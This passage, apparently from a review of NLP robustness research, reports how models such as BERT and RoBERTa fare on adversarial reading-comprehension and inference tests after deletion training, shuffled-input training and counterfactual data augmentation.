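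Augmentation also helped slightly when the passage was altered instead of the question. On ADDSENT, which adds a sentence to the passage that answers a near-copy of the question, BERT-large's F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3. This supports Jia and Liang's explanation that models fail to distinguish the two questions, since training on altered questions gives them practice at telling such questions apart.

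The results of deletion training depended more on the details. The altered stories often ended with the answer as a stray word, which a model could have learned to treat as a sign of missing evidence. When a full sentence containing the answer replaced that word, RoBERTa-large still answered "unknown" to 93.7% of the questions. XLNet-large did so for 73.9% and BERT-large for only 51.9%, apparently because BERT-large had relied on the stray word in many cases.

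Forced invalidation carried over well to other shuffled text. Models trained on shuffled MNLI items marked at least 93.9% of shuffled ANLI items as invalid, without having trained on ANLI. The benefit was smaller for grammatical sentences in which word order changes the meaning. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested this on HANS, a set of inference items whose hypotheses reuse words from the premise. For example, "The judge near the lawyer slept" does not entail "The lawyer slept", although those three words appear together in the premise. Accuracy on non-entailed items of this kind rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. When the hypothesis was a complete clause from the premise, as in "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" and "The judge slept", accuracy rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. The trained models relied less on shared words, but they still wrongly chose entailment most of the time.

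It failed on part of SWAG, a test in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a scene. Shuffling the words in the first sentence still made little difference to the answers. A model can choose the right ending 60% of the time without seeing that sentence, so the data do little to train models to use it.

The clearest limit is that training can help with deleted evidence but not with reversed evidence. Intervention-based training nearly eliminated the errors on deleted evidence, but made no significant difference when Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the stories so that "yes" became "no". This makes sense because the model had learned to say "unknown" when the evidence was gone, while a rewritten story still contains evidence and requires a new answer. Other defences may be similarly narrow. Verified training covers only deletions, and the main test of balanced adversarial training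 used antonyms from the same source as its training examples.

Training on rewritten items might seem the obvious answer, but Chaturvedi and colleagues found them too laborious to produce in the numbers required.

Other researchers have tried counterfactual data augmentation, in which people are paid to make small edits that change an item's label, and models are trained on the original and edited versions together. The results have been disappointing. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that the edited items helped no more on unfamiliar data than a similar number of ordinary new ones, and sometimes made models worse on deliberately difficult examples.

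A likely reason is that people tend to make the same few edits. If they reverse the sentiment of every film review by changing its adjectives and leave the plot description alone, the same description appears in both a positive and a negative review. It then looks irrelevant to the label, even if it would help in other reviews. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proved for a simplified model that edits which change only some of the relevant features can make it perform worse than it would without augmentation.

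More varied edits should then work better, and some evidence suggests they do. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used rewrites that change more than a few words. In sentiment classification, models trained on these rewrites did better on unfamiliar kinds of text than models trained on minimal edits. But this tests general accuracy, whereas a direct test would measure how often the models keep their old answer after a kind of edit absent from their training.
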